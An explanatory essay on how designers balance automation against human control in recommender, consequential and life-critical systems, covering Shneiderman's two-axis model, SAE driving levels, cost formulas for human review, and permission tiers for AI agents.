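# Automation and human control in recommender, consequential and life-critical AI systems

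## The three kinds of application, and automation and control as two scales

Designers of any AI system that acts in the world, or advises people who do, have to set two properties: automation and human control. The degree of automation is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting on it, the machine does without a person. Human control is people's practical power to set the system's goals, steer, override or stop it, or correct it afterwards. Settings that suit software for suggesting films are unlikely to suit software that brakes a car, so it helps to first sort applications by what happens when they go wrong. Researchers have argued for decades about whether a machine that does more must leave people with less control.

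### Three kinds of application

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman sorted applications into three kinds. Recommender systems select or rank content, products or search results for a person, such as the films on a streaming service's home page. Consequential applications make or shape decisions that can do someone substantial good or harm, as when a bank's software scores a loan application. Life-critical systems, such as self-driving cars and pacemakers, can kill or injure people when they fail, often within seconds.

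Shneiderman distinguishes the three kinds of application by how serious a mistake is, whether anyone has time to think before it takes effect, and whether people can undo the damage. A bad film suggestion leads to a dull evening, and viewers may even enjoy an odd one. A doctor or portfolio manager who receives an algorithm's recommendation may have time to question it, consult colleagues or look into the reasons for it. When a car is about to hit a pedestrian, nobody has time to do this, and the collision can't be undone.

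These considerations sometimes conflict. High-frequency trading algorithms have caused "flash crashes" that cost billions of dollars within minutes, too fast for anyone to deliberate. Shneiderman still puts them in the middle group, partly because market managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair the damage. Google Flu Trends went wrong much more slowly. Google built it to predict flu outbreaks so that health officials could direct resources to them. It worked at first but then failed because its programmers had not anticipated how search algorithms and users' behaviour would change, and Google withdrew it after two years.

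A single bad suggestion from a recommender system is trivial, but Shneiderman also warns that malicious actors can manipulate these systems to change election outcomes, spread hateful messages or shift attitudes to vaccination. These harms are serious and hard to undo, so the systems' reputation as mild fits a typical single error better than it fits all the harm they can do to the public.

The boundary between consequential and life-critical applications is also unclear, as medicine shows. In 2020 Shneiderman listed medical systems as consequential, but pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and intensive care units as life-critical. His *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) classed medicine as a whole as life-critical, alongside transport and defence, and kept "consequential" for finance, law and business. Classifying particular uses instead of whole sectors would easily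 resolve the inconsistency, since software that helps a doctor choose between two long-term treatments leaves days to reconsider, while a defibrillator leaves no time.

### Levels of automation

The older way of thinking about automation places every system on a single scale of ten levels. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. In the wording that Shneiderman reproduces, the computer at level 1 "offers no assistance". At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it gives the person "a restricted time to veto". At level 10 it "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human."

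An operator who does nothing at level 5 prevents the action, but at level 6 doing nothing lets it go ahead. The scale marks shifts like this well, but it leaves out the people affected by the machine's action, such as a loan applicant or a pedestrian.

Most people know the idea from cars. SAE International, an engineering society, first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014, largely adopting those of the German Federal Highway Research Institute. The current version is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels depend on who does two jobs. The first is the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, managing speed, and watching and responding to the road, but not choosing the destination. The second is the fallback, which means doing what is needed when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions its makers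 designed it for.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the system is on | Who handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person; the system either steers or manages speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and manages speed; the person watches the road and supervises | The person |
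| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, within set conditions | The person, when the system requests it or the car has an evident fault |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set conditions | The system, for example by pulling onto the shoulder |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive | The system |

The set conditions, which SAE calls the operational design domain, can include types of road, weather, speed and geographical area. Level 4 systems are limited to such conditions, unlike Level 5 systems. Waymo's driverless taxis are the usual example of Level 4, and *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them as such.

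### Control as a second scale

Shneiderman objects to placing full human control at one end of a single line and full automation at the other, because a designer can then add automation only by taking control away. He admits that one of his own textbooks repeated this picture. He proposes a square diagram instead, with automation increasing from left to right and human control increasing from bottom to top, so that a product can score high on both.

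In his view, an elevator belongs in the top right corner, where both automation and human control are high. Passengers press a button, see it light up and watch the floor display, while the machinery coordinates several cars, keeps the doors shut between floors and guards against a fall with triply redundant safety systems. Firefighters can take it over. A phone camera belongs in the same corner. The user frames the picture and picks the moment, and the software sets focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. If it focuses on a bush in front of the person, the user can correct it by touching the screen.

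Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers are below these, at the bottom right, where automation is high and human control is low because nobody could act in time. Shneiderman accepts full computer control here, provided that the systems are very carefully designed, extensively tested and continually monitored in use. Piano playing, cycling and baking are at the top left. People do these things for their own sake, so automating them would defeat the purpose. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are at the bottom left, with little automation or human control.

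The diagram is most useful for comparing designs of one product. Shneiderman's example is pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals, with little automation and little control. Adding sensors and software could vary the dose by time of day, activity and body signs, but the patient would still have no control, and the sensors do not measure the patient's pain. A hand trigger lets the patient request a dose, while a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a cap on the total over one to four hours guard against an overdose. The design he prefers keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to fit each dose to the patient and the disease, and explains to the patient why limits exist. It also links the pumps to a hospital control centre, where staff can monitor hundreds at once. Some of the control added in this design belongs to the hospital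 rather than the patient, and a single vertical axis cannot show that difference.

Shneiderman marks excessive automation and excessive human control as danger zones along the outer edges of the square. He finds excessive automation in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had no training in overriding an automatic flight-control system, and in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, after which US accident investigators warned against adding automation "because we can". Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have blocked. The remedies are often old and simple. Some cars will not start if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, and train control systems stop engineers from taking curves too fast. Some jets lock reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear registers the aircraft's weight on the ground.

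### Objections and replies

Shneiderman concedes that the axes have no units, and names objective measures of control and autonomy as an important direction for research. The lack of a measure matters more than he suggests, because it leaves the placing of any product to the judgement of whoever draws the diagram. He rates elevators high on human control, although a passenger chooses little more than a floor. He rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as having inadequate control, although choosing a destination is much the same sort of choice. An elevator shaft is far more predictable than a street, but predictability is a fact about the surroundings, and it is hard to see why it should count as control.

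Two points weaken the objection. Comparisons within one product often need no units; for example, a trigger clearly gives a patient more control than a drip. The rival scheme also has a similar problem. SAE International states that no test or set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, which manufacturers assign according to what they designed the feature to do. Later work has not solved the problem either. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that existing models may describe a system's design but fall short in showing how the design affects people's behaviour. They propose three qualities of a human-machine pairing to explain this effect, but leave open how to measure those qualities reliably. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning similarly worry that the level schemes may not describe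 what operators do in complex working systems.

Two axes may also be too few. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that combinations of people and machines vary along many dimensions, including how far their tasks overlap, how their contributions are sequenced and what information each has. It criticises Shneiderman's proposal to say "computers in the loop" instead of "humans in the loop" for reducing this variety to a single scale, the same fault he finds in the levels of automation. The criticism applies to the slogan and not to his two-axis diagram, which separates automation from control. Still, the pain pump example suggests the paper is right that control needs dividing further, at least by who holds it.

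A harder objection is that automation and control do trade off within a single act. A driver may gain from automation over a whole journey without losing control, but when the car brakes, more authority for the software over that braking means less for the driver. SAE's allocation of roles supports this. At Levels 1 to 3, the system must disengage immediately when the person asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, for instance in a tight curve or in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage safely. Some Level 4 and 5 vehicles cannot be driven manually, and a passenger may only be able to demand a stop. The driver and software can also steer together instead of taking turns, but this divides authority over the steering without adding to it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) debates the merits of this arrangement.

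Shneiderman replies in his 2022 essay that people care about more than single acts. A programmable thermostat switches the heating on and off automatically, which gives the resident better control of the temperature. Cruise control does the same for speed. The reply works in these cases because the person gives up control of the means but keeps control of the goal, often over a longer time frame. It does not work where the machine is meant to prevent what the person wants to do. Shneiderman asks whether cars should be incapable of going more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. Such a limit would save many lives, but it would also stop a parent racing an injured child to hospital, and better interface design could not remove that trade-off.

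A person in a car cannot control the airbag during a crash. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, insists that people keep "ultimate authority" over AI systems, but only those who design, test and recall an airbag can have that authority over it. Ron Baecker, reviewing Shneiderman's book in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), thought the greatest remaining challenge was in domains where human control may not exist or may not seem possible.

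Finally, defenders of levels can say that Shneiderman attacks a use of them that their makers did not intend. He reads the level schemes as a call for full automation. Yet *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which refined the ten levels by dividing a task into stages, offers its model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. SAE International describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, nor necessarily more sophisticated. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder problem. Emergency braking is not on the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. SAE also advises against the word "control", because saying that a driver "does not have control"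 may wrongly suggest the loss of all human authority, and on this point it is closer to Shneiderman than he allows.

Despite the criticism, the levels still work as descriptions of who does what. But numbering them from 0 to 5 invites people to read them as a ladder, as Božović does in a headline about what it takes to be a Level 5. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that the SAE levels play a part in people's decisions about which car to buy, and that what the scheme covers does not match what its various audiences need. They want the scheme revised but conclude that it is difficult to propose a clearly better one.

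## How stakes, reversibility and time set the degree of automation

A level of automation describes how work is divided between a person and a system. The right level depends on how much harm an error does and whether a person could catch it in time. Six questions cover most of what a designer needs to know, and the answers differ sharply between a film suggestion, a loan decision and emergency braking.

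| Question | Film suggestion | Loan decision | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is an error? | A dull evening | Thousands of dollars | Injury or death |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, by picking another film | Partly | No |
| Is there time for a competent person to judge? | Yes | Yes, usually days | No |
| How many decisions does the system make? | Billions | Thousands | Few per car, but across millions of cars |
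| Would anyone notice an error? | The viewer, at once | The bank sees defaults, but rarely sees good applicants it refused | Yes, but often only after a crash |
| Who might manipulate it? | Anyone who gains from a high ranking | Applicants who falsify documents | Someone who tampers with the sensors |

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes similar criteria for AI that writes, defends and attacks software. He considers reversibility the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". He would let security software block a suspicious source of internet traffic by itself if the block expires automatically, but would have a person approve any machine-written code that affects logins or encryption.

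Automation can also be hard to reverse. A bank that has disbanded its team of loan assessors can't quickly go back to assessing loans by hand. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a protocol from the bank Santander's AI lab, therefore checks for lost expertise and missing manual fallbacks before considering regulation or customers' trust. A job that fails either of the early checks stays with people. The lab chose the weights and thresholds by internal consensus and applied them only to stylised job profiles, so the order of the checks is more useful than the scores.

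If a competent person needs more time than is available, Ghanem argues, nobody can meaningfully approve each action. The organisation must then either let the machine act within limits that people set beforehand or leave the task unautomated. A large number of decisions has a similar effect, even when none of them is urgent. Someone who approves hundreds of nearly always correct outputs a day tends to stop looking closely, and Ghanem expects a careful audit of a sample to catch more errors than approving every output.

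People have to notice an error to stop it before it does harm or to repair the harm afterwards. A bank's accounts eventually show which loans defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Manipulation makes the other answers less reliable. An attacker looks for the cases a system gets wrong, so an error rate measured on ordinary cases will be too low. Ghanem would have people decide whether to retrain a security model or disable a safeguard.

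### When reviewing every case pays

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), the engineer Thomas Sheridan and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing their expected value at detecting a failure. The calculation needs each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and how often failures occur.

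A simpler, common rule for human review is to send an output to a reviewer when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. In the example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss, but not one that costs 40%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, applies the same reasoning to a document check that takes 27 minutes. If a missed error wastes ten hours, checking every document saves time overall when more than 4.5% of them contain an error.

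This rule assumes a perfect reviewer. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, wants banks to count not only the machine errors that reviewers correct, but also the errors they accept and the correct outputs they needlessly change. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) similarly adds the expected cost of the reviewer's own misses and false alarms to the price of a review. With these included, and with an allowance for losses that people can recover later, reviewing every case pays when

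p × d × L × (1 − r) > c + (1 − p) × f × M

where

- p is the machine's error rate
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches
- L is the loss from each error
- r is the share of that loss that people can recover later
- c is the cost of a review, including the cost of delay
- f is the rate at which the reviewer wrongly overrides correct outputs
- M is the loss from each wrong override.

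The left side is the average loss that review prevents per case, and the right side is what review costs. The figures in the three examples below are illustrative.

Suppose half of a service's film suggestions are poor and each poor one wastes five cents' worth of the viewer's time. A reviewer who caught every poor suggestion would save an average of 2.5 cents per suggestion. At $20 an hour, ten seconds of the reviewer's time costs more than five cents, so even perfect review would cost more than it saves. Viewers can also reject a poor suggestion themselves at a glance.

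Suppose an automated system gets 5% of loan decisions wrong (p = 0.05) and a human reviewer catches half of those errors (d = 0.5). Each error costs the bank $5,000, of which it can later recover 40% (r = 0.4). Each review costs $20, and the reviewer wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions (f = 0.03), at $2,000 each. Review then prevents $75 of loss per application but costs $77, including the wrong overrides, so it isn't worth doing. If the reviewer caught 70% of the errors, review would prevent $105 of loss and be worth doing.

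The reviewer's own mistakes account for $57 of the $77. Cutting wrong overrides from 3% to 2% would lower the total to $58, which would make review worthwhile even if the reviewer still caught only half the machine's errors. A perfect reviewer at the same price would be worth adding once the machine's error rate passed about 0.7%, but the reviewer in the example is worth adding only when that rate is above 5.1%. The simple rule can therefore be badly wrong about when to add a person, and d and f have to be measured on real reviewers.

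Reversibility matters as much. If the bank could recover 80% of the loss from an error instead of 40%, review would prevent only $25 of loss per application. If the bank leaves out what a wrongly refused applicant loses, it will set L too low and review too little.

The inequality applies to reviewing every case in full, but the bank could also review fewer cases or shorten each check. Some doubtful applications may have a 10% error rate even when the average is lower. For these, the same reviewer would prevent $150 of loss at a cost of $74, so the bank could send only this group to a person. In an experiment on shorter checks in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer looked for errors planted in AI-written drafts. It caught 32% of them with a single three-minute lookup, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. At a 5% error rate and the same ten-hour loss, one lookup saves a net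 6.6 minutes per draft, while nine lookups save three.

In emergency braking, the driver has no time to review the machine's decision, so d is zero, and the left side is zero whether a collision would cost $10,000 or $10 million. Higher stakes therefore can't make a review worthwhile here, but they are a reason to spend more on lowering the machine's error rate before the car is sold.

Standards other than expected value can also be reasonable. If one error could bankrupt a firm, the firm may sensibly pay for reviews that lose money on average, and many people would object to putting a price on deaths. The result for braking is the same under any standard, because a review that catches nothing has no benefit.

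### Film lists and cockpit warnings

*What Can Be Learnt from Engineering Safety Critical Partly-Autonomous Systems* (Fayollas, Martinie and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the University of Toulouse and Airbus, compares recommender systems with automation in aircraft. It places recommenders at levels 2 to 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, where the software offers a full set of options, a shortlist or a single suggestion, and the person chooses.

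Their comparison is with the Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor in Airbus cockpits, which monitors the engines and other systems and shows pilots warnings along with recovery procedures. When several things fail at once, it selects and orders the warnings based on their priority, the phase of flight and the other failures. For example, it hides the warning for a fault in the auxiliary power unit if it has already detected a fire there. In one of their examples, the autopilot and automatic thrust have both failed, and the display shows an instruction to move the thrust levers by hand. They put this at level 4, and a prioritised list of several procedures at level 3.

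A streaming service and a cockpit display can therefore have the same level of automation but need very different designs. A viewer can ignore the whole list, but a pilot with a failing aircraft has to act on something, and a badly ordered list wastes time. Omissions are also more dangerous in the cockpit, because pilots can question a warning they see but may not know about one the software wrongly hides. In the inequality, filtering can push d towards zero even though a person still makes the final choice.

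A streaming service can learn by trying a new ranking on its customers and dropping it if they dislike it, because each mistake does little harm, but an aircraft manufacturer has to establish that a ranking is sound before anyone flies with it. Fayollas and colleagues point out that machine learning makes this harder, because a system that learns from pilots' choices may change its behaviour after its makers have analysed it. They also want designers to work out how pilots can foresee the effects of following a recommendation, how the system will tell them when its recommendations have become unreliable, and who is liable for a bad one.

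*Engineering Issues Related to the Development of a Recommender System* considers bringing recommenders into cockpits, where they could help crews choose between options during an incident. It notes that none of the application areas in a survey of recommender systems was safety-critical. It is a position paper without an experiment, and the cockpit monitor it discusses is only loosely a recommender, since the monitor's warnings follow fixed priorities instead of a user's tastes.

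### Small harms in large numbers

Recommender systems need significant control even though each suggestion matters very little. If a ranking does an average of a hundredth of a cent of harm per recommendation, a billion recommendations a day do $100,000 of harm a day. Reviewing each one would still cost more than the harm it prevented, because both the cost and the harm grow in proportion to the number of recommendations. Changing the ranking rule can be worthwhile because the company pays for the change once and it affects every recommendation. People at the company have to make that change, since a viewer choosing among ten films can't change the rule.

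Adding up the harm from each recommendation may also understate the total, because recommendations influence each other. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* analyses the feedback loop in which users react to what the system shows them, and traces well-known failures of recommenders to poor handling of that loop. An item that looks harmless alone can be part of a pattern that changes what a person reads or believes, and a reviewer who sees items one at a time would miss the pattern. The same is true of the manipulation that Shneiderman warns about, because a coordinated campaign may consist of thousands of posts that each look unremarkable.

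Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that as an organisation automates more steps of a process, it may lose its manual fallbacks and the process may become hard to recover, even if each step is safe to automate on its own. Their protocol issues a warning when automated steps make up at least 80% of the working time in a process. In their loan example, the warning disappears if the law requires a person to supervise one of the five steps, but that person may still be unable to spot an error in the other four.

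### Does more risk call for more human involvement?

A common rule is that the riskier the decision, the more closely a person should be involved in it. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) turns this rule into a matrix that sets the level of risk from two factors, each ranging from low to high. The first is the AI system's influence, meaning how much weight its output carries against other evidence. The second is the consequence of a wrong decision, which depends on how severe and how likely the harm is and whether anyone could detect the error before it causes harm.

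The level of risk determines the form of oversight. At low to medium risk, the system runs by itself while people monitor it and step in if something looks wrong (human-on-the-loop). At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves each output before it takes effect (human-in-the-loop). At high risk, the system only advises and a person decides (human-in-command).

The paper's worked examples are sensible enough. Software that schedules hospital appointments runs under supervision. Teachers or counsellors check predictions about which students may drop out before acting on them. Loan approval is rated high for both influence and consequence, so a loan officer makes the final decision, although elsewhere in the paper credit approval typically needs only a person to approve the system's output. As the illustrative loan above suggests, a high rating also doesn't show whether the loan officer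 would prevent more losses than they cause.

All three examples leave people plenty of time, so they don't test the rule when time is short, which is where it is weakest. Kandikatla and Radeljić also apply the rule to self-driving cars, where they want a person to confirm safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance, or to keep strict authority over them. This can't work when a crash is a second away. A driver with enough time to confirm a manoeuvre would usually have had enough time to brake. They acknowledge that oversight can cause harmful delays in emergencies, but their matrix doesn't include the time available.

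In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability to compare collision warnings with automatic braking. For a warning to prevent a crash, the computer must detect the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking, and the driver must then respond properly. Automatic braking needs only the first two steps, so it is at least as likely to prevent the crash, and more likely if drivers sometimes fail to respond. But a false alarm is worse with automatic braking, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that whether a person should have final authority depends on the context.

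High-frequency trading combines high stakes with very little time for human review. In the flash crashes that Shneiderman describes, billions of dollars disappeared within minutes, so the matrix would put these trading systems near the top for risk. Yet nobody could approve each trade without giving up high-frequency trading. Shneiderman notes that managers can often repair the damage using the trading logs, so r may be high, which further weakens the case for reviewing individual trades.

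On August 1, 2012, a configuration error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff stopped the system. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, and another company later acquired it. No one could have checked each order, but 45 minutes is long enough for a person to notice that something is wrong and stop all trading. The firm lost an average of almost $10 million a minute, so a reliable alarm and a quick way to stop the system would have been worth a great deal. Whether a person has time to exercise control depends on whether they have to approve a single order or halt the whole system.

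For actions at machine speed, Ghanem proposes that people make their decisions earlier. An accountable person sets which actions the machine may take and within what bounds, and reviews those actions afterwards. Every action within the bounds should be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. If an action falls outside the bounds and can't wait for approval, the machine may not take it.

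This suits the computer security work that Ghanem has in mind, but it applies less well to cars. His approach treats doing nothing as the safe default, and a car that does nothing may kill a pedestrian. For cars, the harm from unnecessary braking has to be weighed against the harm from failing to brake. The common rule still holds in part, because riskier systems deserve more human work. When time is short, people have to do that work in advance, by setting limits and testing, or while watching many decisions at once.

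### Scoring automation by its weakest safeguard

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate expected loss by multiplying three quantities: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given degree of automation, and the average severity of that harm. Under their assumptions, the second quantity equals the probability that a faulty output takes effect before anyone stops it, which corresponds to 1 − d in the inequality above.

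One method scores the degree of automation from 0 to 1 on how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly they would detect a failure. The overall score is the highest of the three, so a system that scores 0.9 for slow detection scores at least 0.9 overall, even if people can easily override it. The reasoning is that one weak safeguard can be enough to let harm through, and an average would hide it. For example, an override button is little use to people who don't know that anything is wrong.

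Under this method, however, a system that decides for itself scores 1 for authority, so its overall score is 1 no matter how quickly people can detect its failures and stop it. Adding an excellent emergency stop to an autonomous trading system would leave the score unchanged. Srivastava and Sah don't follow their own definition when they score Knight Capital's fully autonomous trading at about 0.9 instead of 1. They also score a version with automatic halts and human approval of unusual orders at 0.3, although human approval alone should give at least 0.5.

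Their Knight Capital figures don't favour oversight over testing either. They estimate that the 0.3 version would have cut the loss to about $74 million, and that better testing before release would have cut it to $45 million. Yet they conclude that the firm should have moved money towards controls on the running system. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, halving either one halves the expected loss, so the better investment is whichever is cheaper to halve, but they give no costs for the testing. They also calculate a 98% probability of failure from the size of a single past loss, which is not enough to estimate a probability.

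In their credit example, a lender processes 1,000 applications a month and 3% involve a failure. Human review lowers the share of failures that take effect from 85% to 15%. At $50,000 per harmful failure, this saves $1.05 million a month for $100,000 of oversight. If each harmful failure cost $5,000 instead, review would save $105,000, only $5,000 more than the oversight costs. Their calculation leaves out the cost of wrong overrides, and three a month at $2,000 each would turn that small gain into a net loss.

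Srivastava and Sah have not tested their framework on data. They don't know how steeply the chance of harm rises with automation, or whether the most automated systems also handle the most serious decisions. Their formula assumes that the degree of automation doesn't affect how often a system fails, but they concede that Knight Capital's reliance on automation may have discouraged testing. They also leave open whether the highest of the three scores predicts harm better than the average. To measure the effect of automation, they would want more than 500 expert-coded incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation. They would also need to know how many similar systems ran without incident.

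## Dividing a system into functions, actions and time frames

A single automation level or score for a whole product hides the differences between its parts. A bank's loan software might automatically fetch credit records and calculate a risk score, leave the decision to a loan officer and then pay out the money itself. Calling this system "partly automated" is accurate but doesn't help anyone design it. Dividing the system into parts is more useful, because designers can then ask how bad an error in each part would be, whether people could undo it and whether anyone would have time to catch it.

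### The four stages of a task

In their 2000 model, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation.

| Stage | Loan application | Airbus cockpit monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software fetches credit records | Sensors track the engines and other systems |
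| Analysing it | Software calculates a risk score | Software selects and orders the warnings |
| Choosing an action | A loan officer approves or refuses | Software shows a procedure, and the pilot decides whether to follow it |
| Carrying it out | Software pays out the loan | The pilot moves the thrust levers |

A person makes the choice in both systems, but the loan officer's approval sends out money immediately. The bank could make mistakes easier to reverse by holding each payment for a day, and the other three stages would stay the same.

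Automating the early stages also limits what a person can do later. If the software fetches another applicant's credit record by mistake, even a careful officer may reach the wrong decision. An officer who can open the record and check the name has more control than one who sees only the score, although both have the final say.

The stages describe only one pass through one task, however, while a car performs dozens of tasks, some of them at the same time.

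### Degree of control, shared control and time frames

In his 2022 essay, Shneiderman suggests several types of control that designers can combine. Degree of control means people choose how much automated help they want with a task. For example, a driver can park by hand or let the car do it. In shared control, the person controls some features of a task while the computer handles others. For example, someone using satellite navigation sets the destination, means of transport and departure time. The software proposes routes based on traffic, and the user may then pick a more scenic one.

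He illustrates the approach with five of the many tasks in driving:

| Task | Division of control |
|---|---|
| Choosing and changing the route | Mostly the person, with suggestions from the car |
| Responding to emergency vehicles | Entirely the person |
| Parking | Mostly the car |
| Controlling speed | The person chooses a speed, and cruise control can hold it |
| Following a lane | Entirely the car, in some circumstances |

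He leaves emergency vehicles to the driver because they operate in unpredictable circumstances and police may give hand signals or spoken instructions. This entry is the most open to dispute, since a driverless taxi has no driver to interpret them. The tasks also interact. A driver who has left speed and lane-following to the car may have to take over both when an ambulance appears, so a division that is sensible for each task can still demand too much of a driver who must take over several at once.

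Dividing control by time frame lets a machine act in the moment while people keep control over longer periods. Shneiderman finds at least four time frames in aircraft operations. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, and pilots control the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers make hourly decisions about speed, altitude and changes to the flight plan. Airline managers also make weekly maintenance decisions, using recorded engine data from each plane and from all planes of the same design.

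People can't approve an engine adjustment every millisecond, but they still control the engines through slower decisions. NASA's Mars rovers similarly steer around obstacles and point their own antennas and solar panels, while controllers on Earth choose destinations and deal with equipment failures. Slower control can replace faster control only if the machine can't do too much damage between human decisions. A weekly review of engine data can't help an aircraft already in trouble, so the pilots need their own controls as well.

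### The pain pump, function by function

Shneiderman's pain pump, which also serves patients with severe cancer or in hospice care, shows why it matters who controls each function. His four designs divide the work differently:

| Design | When a dose comes | Who or what sets its size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain drip | At regular intervals | Staff, in advance | It doesn't respond to changes in pain |
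| Automated pump | When software decides, using the time of day, activity and body sensors | Software | The sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels |
| Patient's trigger | When the patient squeezes it, within limits | The patient, within limits | It doesn't adapt the dose to the patient's illness |
| Trigger with software | When the patient squeezes it, within limits | Software, using data on the patient and the disease | A software error could affect many patients |

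The automated pump fails at the first stage of the task, acquiring information, because it has no measure of the patient's pain. A better dosing algorithm wouldn't fix this. A patient who squeezes the trigger is reporting pain as well as requesting a dose, which supplies the missing information.

The lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses isn't enough to prevent an overdose by itself. A six-minute lockout allows ten doses an hour, or forty in four hours, so the pump also needs its cap on the total dose over 1 to 4 hours. If the cap were twenty doses in four hours, a patient could still get frequent relief during a bad half hour, but one who pressed the button constantly would reach the cap in just under two hours.

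The hospital control centre in the fourth design adds control over longer periods. Besides monitoring the pumps, its staff respond to power cuts and other failures, review records of past use and collect data to improve the next generation of pumps.

Shneiderman rates the fourth design high on human control, but in one respect the patient has less control than with the simple trigger, because software chooses the size of the dose. Explaining the limits may make them easier to accept but doesn't let the patient change them. Giving up this control may well be worthwhile, since the software can take account of things the patient doesn't know. Shneiderman also notes dangers with young and old patients, and a patient who can't use the trigger reliably would need a different division of control.

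### One agent, three kinds of application

Dividing systems up matters even more for general-purpose AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent planning a trip might recommend a hotel, pay for it and move a medical appointment that clashes with the dates, all in one session. It is a recommender system when it suggests the hotel and a consequential application when it pays. Moving the appointment is a small matter if it is a routine check-up, but could be life-threatening if it delays urgent treatment. The kind of application therefore depends on the action, and sometimes on details that the action's name doesn't reveal.

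Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role that the user plays:

- **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request or makes suggestions.
- **Collaborator:** the user and agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over.
- **Consultant:** the agent takes the lead and asks for feedback and preferences, but the user may have no way to take over directly.
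- **Approver:** the agent does the work and the user approves or refuses what it proposes.
- **Observer:** the agent works by itself and the user watches.

The running example is a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator decides which reports and datasets to look for, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages. A collaborator might leave the reading to the agent but analyse the data personally. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and findings, and the agent makes the changes.

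Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A capable agent can still be designed to consult its user before every action. They also separate an agent's autonomy from what its tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may stop often to ask for feedback. Designers can therefore reduce risk by removing a tool as well as by requiring approval, and removing a tool doesn't require the user's attention afterwards.

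A single role for the user would not suit the whole trip. The user could be an observer while the agent compares hotels, an approver when it pays, and an operator when it deals with the hospital.

### Permissions for each action

A simple permission table can sort an agent's actions by stakes and reversibility.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | The agent acts and keeps a log, as when it edits a saved draft | The agent acts within a limit and tells the user at once, as when it books an expensive room with free cancellation |
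| **Hard to undo** | The agent acts within a small limit and asks before exceeding it, as when it pays a $10 non-refundable fee | The agent asks every time and shows the consequences, or leaves the action to the user, as with cancelling a hospital appointment |

Coding agents already use similar rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action for its coding agent. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder because programmers can review those changes with version control, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, first go through an automatic check.

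Even read-only access can do lasting harm, because a leaked medical record can't be made private again. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. But 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, slightly more than the 56.1% who would never give it full administrator powers. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion, perhaps because backups can make it reversible.

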